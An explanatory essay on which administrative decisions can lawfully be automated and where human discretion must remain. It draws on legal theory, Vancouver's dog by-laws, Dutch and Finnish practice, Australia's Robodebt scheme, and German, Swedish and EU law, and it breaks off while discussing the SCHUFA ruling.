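# Which decisions can be left to algorithms, and where human discretion must be kept

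## What is a discretionary decision, and what changes when an algorithm takes part?

Public authorities make a vast number of decisions about individuals, such as who gets a student grant, what a driver pays for speeding and whether a migrant may stay. For most of the twentieth century, an official with a file made each of these decisions. Computers now make many of them outright and influence many others by scoring applicants, summarising files or recommending an outcome. Private bodies such as insurers and employers use computers in much the same way.

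Some of these decisions only apply a rule. Others require discretion, which is the power to choose where no rule fixes the outcome, and the duty to choose by reasoning about the particular case. Lawyers have long argued about discretion, mostly because they feared officials had too much of it. A more recent fear is that computers might leave officials with too little.

### Two decisions about dogs

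*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) contrasts two decisions that the city of Vancouver, Canada, makes about dogs. The simpler one is whether to issue a dog licence. Under the City of Vancouver's *Animal Control By-law No. 9150*, anyone who keeps a dog older than three months must hold an annual licence. The owner fills in the form, pays the fee and gets the licence, now through the City of Vancouver's *Dog licences and tags* web page. City staff do not judge whether the owner deserves a dog. If a clerk failed to process the application, a court could order the city to issue the licence. The decision is rule-bound, meaning that once the facts are known, the outcome follows from stated rules.

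The harder decision is whether a dog is "aggressive". When McCann was writing, the by-law applied that word to any dog that had a "known propensity, tendency, or disposition to attack without provocation", or that had bitten a person or domestic animal without provocation. The owner then had to muzzle the dog in public and confine it securely at home. A form can't establish whether a dog has a propensity to attack, so somebody has to hear from the owner and the neighbour who complained, and work out whether a lunge at a jogger was a one-off. Lawyers would call this an evaluative judgement, which means deciding whether the facts meet an open standard.

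The city has since dropped the "propensity" wording. *A By-law to amend Animal Control By-law No. 9150 regarding aggressive dogs* (City of Vancouver, 2022), in force since January 1, 2023, defines an aggressive dog as one that has bitten or "displayed aggressive behaviour" without provocation. Such behaviour includes chasing a person or animal in a hostile manner. The test is now the dog's conduct rather than its character, and conduct is probably easier to prove. Someone must still decide what was hostile and what amounted to provocation, so a clerk couldn't apply the rule from a form. Before sending the owner a notice, the officer now has to consider the available history of the dog and owner, any witness statements and any reports from qualified professionals.

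Once a dog counts as aggressive, the officer has a different kind of choice to make. The officer may attach conditions to the dog's licence at any time and for any duration, combining freely from the eleven listed in the by-law, including a one-metre leash, a muzzle, a warning sign, neutering and half a million dollars of liability insurance. No fact about the dog determines whether its owner must put up a sign, so the officer has discretion in the strict sense. McCann uses "discretion" both for this choice and for the judgement about the dog, and in practice the two do overlap. But an officer can be mistaken about whether a dog attacked someone, while it is much less clear what it would mean to be mistaken in preferring a short leash to a muzzle.

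*Relief and Rehabilitation of Aggressive Dogs* (Yong, 2022), a city analyst's presentation to the council, lists for 2021 23,356 dog licences, 822 calls about possible aggressive incidents and 24 determinations that a dog was aggressive. There were nearly a thousand licences for every determination, so most of the labour a computer could save is in licensing, which needs the least thought.

Few decisions are entirely rule-bound or entirely discretionary. Even the dog licence involves some judgement, since the city waives the fee if an inspector "is satisfied" that the dog has special training to assist a disabled person. McCann finds the same mixture in Canada's 1917 income tax statute, which set a formula for the tax but let the minister decide one of its inputs, a "reasonable" allowance for depreciation. The car insurance seller in British Columbia is near the rule-bound end of the spectrum,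 with no say over the basic tariff. The minister in Newfoundland and Labrador is near the discretionary end, with the power to refuse a licence under the Fish Inspection Act without giving a reason. Immigration decisions mostly fall in between.

### What lawyers mean by discretion

The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart presented a paper on discretion to a group of Harvard law professors in November 1956. It went unnoticed in archives for half a century, until the Harvard Law Review published it as *Discretion* (2013). Hart began by asking what discretion is, why legal systems tolerate it, whether they must, which values it threatens or serves, and how to get its benefits with the least harm.

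Hart distinguishes having *a* discretion, which is the authority to choose, from acting *with* discretion, which is choosing well, with a certain kind of wisdom or deliberation. An animal control officer who picked licence conditions by rolling dice would have the authority but would not be using it wisely. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, reads Hart as placing discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, where the person choosing appeals to rational principles rather than whim. On this view, discretion is a part of law that officials can exercise well or badly.

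Canadian courts take a similar view. Justice Rand wrote in *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959) that there is no "absolute and untrammelled" discretion in public law, so even a minister with no duty to give reasons may not refuse a licence out of spite. McCann writes that the person affected has a right to the exercise of discretion, but not to a particular outcome. Canadian lawyers call a decision discretionary even when the facts and the law leave only one reasonable answer, because the official still has to reason towards it.

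Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, instead distinguished two weak senses of discretion from a strong one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his examples. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgement but the order supplies the standard. A baseball umpire has it in another weak sense, because nobody can overturn the call. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion, because the order gives no standard for choosing among them.

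Dworkin thought strong discretion undesirable in judges, and McCann agrees that officials rarely have it. But Dworkin found it strange to call it discretion when someone settles a hard question by the community's moral standards, and McCann does not. McCann's broader usage gives the argument in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* much of its reach. If only strong discretion counted, officials would hardly ever exercise any, and an objection to automating it would apply to almost nothing. Because McCann counts every use of judgement, the objection extends to decisions as small as the fee waiver for guide dogs.

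In his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*, the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion as an officer's freedom to choose among courses of action "and inaction" (quoted in Goldsmith and Yang, 2026, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). Under this definition, an officer who hears about a snarling dog and does nothing may also have exercised discretion, and probably nobody will ever review that decision.

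Davis believed that American government had accumulated a vast amount of unnecessary discretion. He wanted to cut that back and to confine, structure and check the rest. He also warned that discretion can shrink too far, and that somebody must then act to recreate it. McCann notes that computers appear once in Davis's book, doing most of the work on old-age and survivors' claims, where the answers were already settled.

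### Why legislatures leave choices open

Hart thought discretion was unavoidable because people who make rules lack full information about the future and a full understanding of their own aims. The second limit is easier to miss. For example, a council that legislates against aggressive dogs has not yet decided how much risk it will accept from a frightened rescue dog, and it may not know until such a case arises.

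Legislators often know this, and McCann argues that they grant discretion on purpose, hoping that workable principles will develop from experience with cases. They also want to use what front-line staff know. Yong recommended matching licence conditions to the severity and causes of each incident, which only someone who has looked into the incident can do.

Schneider (1992) observed in *Discretion and Rules* that rules are bound to be incomplete, ambiguous and in some cases unfair, and that giving discretion to the people who apply them reduces these faults. But discretion also weakens the advantages of having rules and creates a risk of abuse.

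An official who has been given a discretion may not fetter it, which means giving it up by binding oneself in advance to a policy, a formula or another person's view. An officer may follow a guideline while remaining free to depart from it, but one who resolved to declare every dog aggressive after a second complaint, or who accepted a veterinarian's opinion without question, would be fettering. McCann cites a Canadian case in which a visa officer adopted the decision of someone who had no power to make it. The officer was entitled to that person's information but still had to make the decision.

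The body that grants a discretion is in a different position, because it can transfer the discretion to someone else or remove it. In March 2020 Vancouver's council asked its staff to draft a definition under which a dog would count as aggressive if a qualified veterinarian or behaviourist, after an assessment, believed that it was. Staff advised against requiring an assessment every time, because of the cost and the delay. If the council had gone ahead, it would have been rewriting the test, not fettering anyone's discretion.

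Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can be challenged on it and bears consequences. Having a human decide does not guarantee it. A council motion from the City of Vancouver (2020) noted that a judge had held that the aggressive-dog designation was not a "decision" open to judicial review, and Yong reported two years later that owners still had no process for relief. Owners can now ask the city to lift the label, typically after twelve months without a verified complaint, but this is much less than an appeal against the original finding. No algorithm was involved, so the case is a reason not to compare automated decisions with an idealised human alternative.

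### From the counter to the system designer

Political scientists came to discretion from the other end, by watching the people who use it. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about front-line officials, whom he called street-level bureaucrats: public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. Lipsky claimed that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure effectively *become* public policy. By that reasoning Vancouver's policy on aggressive dogs is whatever its ten animal control officers do about them. (The political theorist Bernardo Zacka has since argued that public agencies depend on the moral agency of such people.)

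*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed the work of the officials Lipsky described. Its best example is the Dutch student grant. In the early days, officials knew their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education.

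The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the earlier steps. A template letter needs fixed categories of decision, fixed categories need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs the same information from everybody. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible, but they were pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy.

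A new statute in 1986 then spelled out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials who had allocated the grants. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, the agency's system took income figures from the tax authorities, and the form processors began to disappear as well. The remaining staff built and maintained the system or answered questions and complaints about it, an arrangement the paper's title calls a system-level bureaucracy.

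Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the penalty or drop the case. Then the Netherlands moved these offences out of criminal law. Cameras recorded the number plate, and a central agency sent a fixed fine with no human involvement. Proof that a traffic sign had been missing could once have persuaded a prosecutor to reduce the fine, but it no longer helped.

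In both cases, officials lost discretion through changes in the law as well as through automation. The grants officials had lost most of theirs in practice before 1986, but it took a statute to make the loss official. The prosecutor could no longer be lenient because the law had stopped allowing it. According to Bovens and Zouridis, automation pushes an organisation to centralise and to formalise its rules, and formal rules then make further automation easier.

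Some of the discretion had also moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who now had to decide how to define vague terms and how to turn a statute into a decision tree. The student grants system used a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule gets every case wrong, rather than only some as an official at a counter would, and the students affected never meet the designer.

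Bovens and Zouridis thought the new systems applied the law more exactly than people had, and a program cannot be prejudiced by seeing someone's car through the window. They limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. On their account, laws with an if/then structure favour the change, while a statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to program.

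Goldsmith and Yang review the two decades of argument that followed between scholars who think technology curtails front-line discretion and those who think it enables it. The evidence supports both views, depending on the task. Automation removes choice from routine work, and better information can improve judgement in complicated cases. They cite a 2007 study of Dutch subsidy allocation by Jorna and Wagenaar, in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Discretion can apparently survive where the records don't show it, which makes any estimate of how much has disappeared rather unreliable.

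### Deciding, supporting, and three kinds of algorithm

The Dutch speeding fine is an automated decision because it takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. In decision support, an algorithm scores, summarises or recommends, and a person decides. McCann imagines this at British Columbia's animal welfare society, which finds new owners for abandoned dogs. A program reads the adoption form and recommends approval, rejection or a closer look. An employee checks what the program has highlighted, reads the rest for anything that contradicts the recommendation, finds nothing and follows it. In McCann's view, the employee has retained discretion.

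On an organisation chart, the grants official of the early 1980s worked under the same arrangement, in which a computer proposed a decision and a person made the final one. But the employee with the adoption form had formed a view of the case, while the official with the button had not. The label "decision support" is therefore of little use without knowing what the person actually does.

Algorithms also come in different kinds. In McCann's broad sense, an algorithm is any encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output by specified calculations, so a tax formula on paper counts as one. The oldest kind is hand-written rules. People write every step, as they did for Dutch student grants, so anyone with access and patience can read the steps and find an error.

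Developers build a model learned from data by supplying past cases with their outcomes, rather than by writing its steps. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs closely match those outcomes. Vancouver could in principle train such a model to score incoming calls by their resemblance to calls that ended in a determination. The model would reproduce the good and bad habits of the officers who made those determinations, and with 24 determinations a year, there would be very little training data. People would still have to choose what the model predicts and what score prompts a visit from an officer, and these choices are easy to mistake for technical settings.

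Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from vast quantities of it and are then trained further to follow instructions. Such a model could read the witness statements about a dog, summarise them, recommend conditions and draft the notice to the owner, including the reasons. Given the same file twice, it may produce different answers, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its recommendation. Goldsmith and Yang are hopeful because an official can question such a system and refine its answers, which may make the official's own judgement more reflective. The hope is reasonable, but so far they support it mainly with conceptual argument and illustrative cases.

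Language models also weaken the technical barrier that Bovens and Zouridis described. In 2002 a law full of open standards was hard to automate because no one could write it out as if/then steps. A language model doesn't need those steps, and it will produce an answer about "provocation" as readily as one about an unpaid fee. Whether an office should accept that answer is a legal and moral question. McCann's claim that an algorithm is never itself a site of discretion applies to all three kinds of algorithm.

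## When is it unproblematic to let an algorithm decide?

If an algorithm cannot exercise discretion, the obvious decisions to give it are the ones that need none. Under McCann's test, an algorithm may decide where the legislature has left minimal discretion and where people can break the decision into "discrete, expressible rules or operations reflecting the direction of the legislature". The last phrase is important because the program has to apply the legislature's rules, not just some rules consistently.

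McCann's test depends on the statute, not on how sophisticated the software is, so the result would be the same for a spreadsheet and a language model. Australia's Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, had already taken a similar position in 2004. It concluded that a computer system that makes decisions, rather than helping a person make them, would generally be suitable only for the non-discretionary elements of those decisions.

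### The clear cases

British Columbia rations some hunting by lottery. Its Wildlife Act lets the minister set up a random draw among applicants, and McCann gives the moose draw as an example. Nobody compares the hunters' merits, so a computer that picks the names does the same job as drawing tickets from a drum. A disappointed hunter can complain that the draw was rigged or that his name was left out, but not that nobody considered his circumstances. An official who drew lots among applicants for a discretionary benefit would be acting arbitrarily, but the moose draw is lawful because the legislature authorised a random draw.

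British Columbia's car insurance sellers are a similar case, because they read the basic price off a tariff. But the public insurer must set the formula behind the tariff, and McCann says this takes real discretion. The fact that a computer can safely do the seller's arithmetic doesn't mean it could safely set the tariff.

Tax formulas are the third clear case. In all three, a clerk would have had no authority to interpret the rules creatively. McCann usually objects that algorithms fix one meaning of the law and eliminate the alternatives. Here the legislature has already done that, so the person affected loses very little when an algorithm replaces the clerk.

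Automation may also benefit the person affected by reducing errors. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), points out that complicated statutes, frequent amendments and high staff turnover make human errors likely. A clerk has to remember which rate applied in which year, and a well-built program will apply the right one every time. Most of the Australian government's automated decisions come from fairly simple systems of this kind. The department's examples include registering business names and approving low-risk applications for drone noise certificates, though someone must first decide which applications are low-risk.

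### Where discretion hides

A decision that looks like arithmetic can depend on an earlier judgement. Canada's 1917 income tax, for example, allowed a "reasonable" deduction for depreciation, and the minister judged what was reasonable. If a programmer had set the allowance at five per cent of the purchase price, the program would have run without error, but a fixed rate would have replaced the minister's judgement without anyone having decided that it should.

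The only honest options are for an official to supply the figure and leave the rest to the computer, or for the legislature to fix a schedule of rates. A schedule makes full automation legitimate, but it treats a machine that wears out in two years the same as one that lasts for twenty.

Turning legal text into code creates more choices. The Attorney-General's Department warns that the law can be misrepresented, oversimplified or misunderstood when it is coded, through anything from a typing error to a mistake in the logic. Even a careful programmer has to settle questions that the drafters of the statute probably never considered, such as how to round a figure, whether two similar employer names belong to one firm, or what the program should do when a piece of evidence is missing. The answer to that last question can determine who owes the government money.

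A clerk who gets an unforeseen case can put it aside and ask a supervisor, but a program will process it like any other unless its designers have given it a way to recognise such cases and pass them on. So somebody has to check whether each input and each step is rule-bound, not just the decision as a whole, and what happens when the facts don't fit the form.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. In theory it was a good candidate for automation, because the benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and once those earnings are known, calculating the benefit is arithmetic. A 2001 provision also let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

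Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. For years the government had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to start an investigation. Officers read the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details before deciding whether to raise a debt.

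Under Robodebt, the department could record a debt on the basis of the mismatch alone. It set out to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later added more years. It wrote to recipients, telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often the whole year. It then recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

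To see the error, suppose a woman spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, then finds a job, leaves benefit and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She reports it all truthfully. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose she received a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On earnings of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system records an overpayment of A$450. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her apparent income in the fortnights when she had a job, but this doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming anything then.

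Few recipients had the steady income that averaging requires. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reports in an article on Austaxpolicy that among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for the main unemployment and student benefits, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. The calculation could therefore hardly ever show how much someone had been overpaid. Some people really had been overpaid, so the figures don't imply that nine in ten debts were wholly false.

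One recipient, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit for the second. The department averaged her wages over the whole year. In November 2019 the government conceded in her test case that her debt was invalid.

The Federal Court of Australia ruled more broadly in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Justice Murphy declared that where a benefit depended on fortnightly income, a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. His declaration applies whether a computer or an official calculated the debt. The department ran a manual version of the program in 2015, which also raised debts from the tax data when people didn't respond.

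However, automation made the error enormous, and the scheme's design made it hard to correct. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. In pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so averaging was always likely to be the normal outcome rather than a last resort. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system.

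The government had many warnings. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers doubted that averaging complied with the statute. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averaging in others. Because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The Ombudsman, who might have stopped the scheme, reported in April 2017 that its debts were accurate on the available information.

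Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded or cancelled these debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), Justice Beach approved up to A$548.5 million in compensation and costs, on top of A$112 million from 2021. He noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement allows some bereaved relatives to claim. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026), whereas ministers had expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

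People chose the scheme's rule and defended it, and a better program applying the same rule would have sent out the same false debts. In 2021, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and was inclined to see it as a massive "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then obtained documents he had not seen, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The 2026 settlement covers a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, but no trial has tested that claim.

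McCann's test does rule out Robodebt, but only because of that last phrase about the legislature's direction. The decision called for little discretion and the averaging rule was expressible, but it wasn't the rule in the statute. The test is much less useful for detecting bad data. The online system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name, which would have produced false debts even under a lawful rule. The test also doesn't require that people be able to get mistakes corrected. A decision that calls for little discretion is therefore not always safe to leave to an algorithm. The rule must also be lawful, the data must be right, and correction must be easy for the kind of person likely to need it.

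### Granting by computer, refusing by hand

Finnish agencies limit the harm an automated mistake can do by automating only approvals and leaving refusals to officials. In October 2023, the Finnish Immigration Service began a pilot with residence permits for university and exchange students. Students who have applied online, paid the fee, proved their identity in person and met every requirement can receive a permit without an official deciding the case. An application that is unclear or seems to fall short always goes to an official, according to Finland Today (2023).

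The Finnish Immigration Service has since extended the arrangement, starting with researchers who want to renew their permits, according to its *Automated decisions possible for researchers who apply for an extended permit* (2025). People still decide whether to withdraw a permit. Uniarts Helsinki's student notice *Migri informs* explains that a specialist assesses each possible withdrawal individually, after asking for the student's opinion.

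Finnish Customs does the same thing on a far larger scale. It made about 3.76 million decisions in 2022, and 96 per cent of them were automatic. The system follows rules that officials wrote in advance and uses no machine learning. With narrow exceptions, it issues only decisions that accept the customer's claim, and it never imposes a sanction. Since January 2024 it has also been able to grant some requests for review in which the customer brings a new claim or new evidence, but only an official can refuse such a request.

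This works because wrong approvals and wrong refusals harm different parties. A wrongly accepted customs declaration costs the state some revenue, which it can usually bear, while a wrongly refused permit can set a student back a year. Robodebt had this backwards, since the computer could impose a debt on someone who had not responded, and that person then had to find an official who would remove it. Finnish Customs also lets some cases lapse automatically when the customer does nothing, but the customer can simply submit a new declaration.

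One-sided automation is stricter than McCann's test, which would allow a computer to refuse a dog licence to an owner who hadn't paid. It also doesn't suit decisions where approving one person's application harms someone else. In a moose lottery, each permit granted is one that somebody else doesn't get. The same problem arises whenever a grant burdens a neighbour or a competitor, and Finnish Customs generally doesn't automate decisions that concern other parties. A mistaken approval can also lead to a harder case later, because withdrawing a permit from a student who has already moved to Finland is worse for everyone than refusing it at the start.

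Some approvals also need judgement. According to IEU Monitoring's account of the Finnish proposals, asylum applications stay with officials because they require individual examination and an overall view. A computer that approved only the claims that looked strong on a form would spare those applicants a wait, but someone would have to define "strong" for every country and every kind of persecution.

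### What a rigid rule costs

Even a lawful rule with perfect data will sometimes give a result that would have embarrassed the people who wrote it. McCann draws on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to describe the trade-off. A rule without exceptions offers certainty, predictability and stability, but people give up some fairness and the chance, at least in theory, of the right result in every case.

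Equal treatment is usually considered an advantage of rules, and the Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* lists it as a benefit because the system handles all similar applications in the same way. But "similar" here means similar in the respects that the rule mentions, so a rule treats like cases alike very reliably but also treats some unlike cases alike. For example, the Dutch driver who passed a spot where the speed sign was missing got the same fine as the driver who ignored a visible sign.

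McCann regards the balance as a political choice within constitutional limits. In Canada, for instance, a crude rule may not discriminate or arbitrarily deprive people of liberty or security. Within those limits, the size of the loss in an unusual case seems a better guide to whether an algorithm can decide than how often such cases occur. A hunter who misses the draw because of a quirk in the rules can apply again, but someone who loses a fortnight's benefit may be unable to pay the rent, even if the system treated a million others correctly.

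Legislatures can sometimes make a fixed rule fairer by making it more detailed, without adding any discretion. Australia's fortnightly income test makes the benefit follow a person's actual need through the year, and a computer could still apply it to accurate payslips. An annual test would not have been absurd either. A reader's comment under Whiteford's article points out that Australia's Family Tax Benefit is based on annual income, which leads to overpayments and underpayments for families whose earnings vary. A legislature may accept those errors in exchange for a simpler rule, but Robodebt's managers made that choice themselves and applied it to people whose benefits had been paid on different terms.

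The other remedy is to let an official depart from the rule. This brings back some of the unevenness the rule was meant to remove, and it favours people who know they can ask for an exception. The remedy may not be worth these drawbacks for small sums, but it almost certainly is where a mistake could take away someone's income or home.

### Conditions for leaving a decision to an algorithm

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated government decisions come with a clear path to review, a plain explanation on the department's website, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also asked the government to consider a body that would monitor and audit such systems. Combined with McCann's test and the Finnish practice, this gives a reasonable checklist:

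- The law fixes the outcome once the facts are known, and it fixes the inputs too. Where it uses a word like "reasonable", an official supplies the value.
- Someone with legal training has compared the program with the statute and written down every choice that the statute left open.
- The data measure what the law makes relevant, over the right period. An annual total is not evidence of what happened in a particular fortnight.
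- The organisation has evidence for a debt or penalty before it imposes one. A failure to reply may end an application, but it does not prove that anyone owes money.
- Doubtful cases go to an official with the power to decide either way. So do refusals, unless a wrong refusal would cost the person very little.
- People can reach a human being by telephone or in person to correct a mistake, and the organisation stops collecting money while a dispute is open.
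- When a tribunal finds an error in one case, someone checks whether the program is repeating it in others.
- Officials regularly check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody has complained about.
- A named official has approved the use of automation, with published reasons, before the system goes live.

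## Where have legislatures drawn the line?

A checklist is only advice, which an agency under pressure to save money can ignore, but a legislature can write into law which decisions a computer may make alone. Some laws forbid automation where an official has discretion, and Germany is the clearest example. Others require human involvement where a decision could seriously harm someone, and Canada is the clearest example of this approach. In 2026, Australia passed a more unusual Act, which expressly lets computer programs exercise discretion but sets conditions that may remove most of that permission.

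### Germany keeps discretion for officials

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017. Under *§ 35a VwVfG*, reproduced in German by Lexmea, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

German lawyers distinguish *Ermessen* from a margin of assessment. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the facts are settled, such as the animal control officer's choice between a muzzle and a short leash. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the facts meet an open standard. It exists only where the courts do not fully re-examine the official's judgement, as with many examination marks.

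Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the legislature wanted to confine automation to situations that computers could manage easily and that courts could review completely. It also wanted to choose those situations itself. An agency with a perfectly rule-bound task must therefore wait for a law or regulation that permits automation, and few have arrived. The main examples are broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. (German scholars also cite traffic lights, since a red light is legally an order to whoever is approaching it.)

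Read literally, the ban in § 35a would allow a computer to make even some decisions that apply open standards, such as "prevailing public interest". German courts fully review how officials apply many of these standards and can replace an official's answer with their own. The official therefore formally has no margin of assessment, and the decision counts as bound by law. Some scholars want to read the ban more broadly, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that in the provision's history.

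So the strictest of these laws doesn't clearly exclude evaluative judgement. This probably did little harm before language models, but now the only firm obstacle to automating such judgement is that a legal provision must permit it.

Two other borderline cases depend on a country's idea of discretion. German lawyers call discretion "reduced to zero" when the facts of a case leave only one lawful choice, and German scholars think automation may then be lawful. They treat it as a borderline case when an authority has bound itself by internal guidelines. A Canadian court would still call a decision discretionary when only one reasonable answer remained, and might well regard binding guidelines as fettering discretion. Automating decisions with only one lawful choice is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to give the particular case some thought to notice that it leaves only one.

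In Germany, the same kind of tax assessment can be automatic for one taxpayer and manual for another. Under § 155(4) of the tax code, the tax office may assess tax automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. An official handles a return when a risk management system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the form.

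For mass procedures this seems the better design, because the danger in automation often comes from unusual facts rather than unusual statutes. But the risk criteria are confidential, so a taxpayer can't tell what the system would treat as unusual. The general Administrative Procedure Act provides only part of this protection. It requires an authority to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss, but it doesn't specify how the person should get them to an official.

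Scholars tend to think that a decision automated without the legal provision § 35a requires is unlawful but not void, and that a court may disregard the error as one of form. But if the computer exercised discretion that the law reserved for an official, the error is one of substance, and the decision may be void.

Seven German states have copied § 35a, but Bavaria's 2022 Digital Act omits the ban on automating discretion. Bavarian authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness and objectivity. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find and always available. For someone refused by an automated system, being able to reach an official may be more useful than the ban, provided that the official can change the decision.

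These German rules do little to restrict algorithms that only advise officials. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials who work with an algorithm may stop exercising their discretion and simply accept its recommendation. An official who routinely did this would still comply with § 35a.

### Finland asks about the case, and Sweden hardly asks

Finland's rule, in force since May 2023, depends on what a case requires rather than on what power the statute grants. Under the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The second option would suit Canada's "reasonable" depreciation allowance of 1917 well.

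The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) says its staff assess in advance which factors allow or prevent automation, and an officer handles any application that doesn't meet the conditions. The office also publishes a decision describing each automated procedure. If the computer only drafts a decision and an officer verifies and finalises it, the decision is not automated under Finnish law.

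PRH bases its automatic rules on legislation or on "established decisional practice". If officials have answered a borderline question the same way for ten years, the agency can turn that practice into a program, which is efficient and treats people consistently. But doing so removes the officials' freedom to make an exception in the eleventh year. Finnish law softens this by generally requiring that people can ask the authority, free of charge, to correct an automated decision.

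Sweden has no comparable limit. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several officials together, or automatically. The section makes no exception for discretionary decisions and doesn't require a further statute before an agency automates them.

Swedish law restrains automated decisions through general duties that apply largely regardless of how an authority reaches its decision. The authority must have a legal basis for what it does, act objectively, investigate the case sufficiently and normally give reasons for a decision that affects someone appreciably. A program that refused home help without considering the applicant's illness would break these duties, just as a careless official would.

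The Swedish approach has an advantage, because laws that ban a technique tend to become outdated, as the German difficulty with language models suggests. But it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a computer can meet the duties in a given kind of case, so the first person to find out that it can't may be someone who has been wrongly refused.

### The European Union and the decisive score

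Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether or not the decision involves discretion, and it covers decisions by banks and employers as well as public authorities.

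A body may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Where a statute authorises the automation, the safeguards depend on that statute, which is one reason § 35a requires a specific legal provision.

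A decision can count as significant even when little money is at stake. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The word "solely" appears to leave a large loophole, because an organisation could have an employee press a button at the end of the process. The Court of Justice closed part of it in the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and landlords. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but only a general outline of the method, and maintained that its customers made the decisions.

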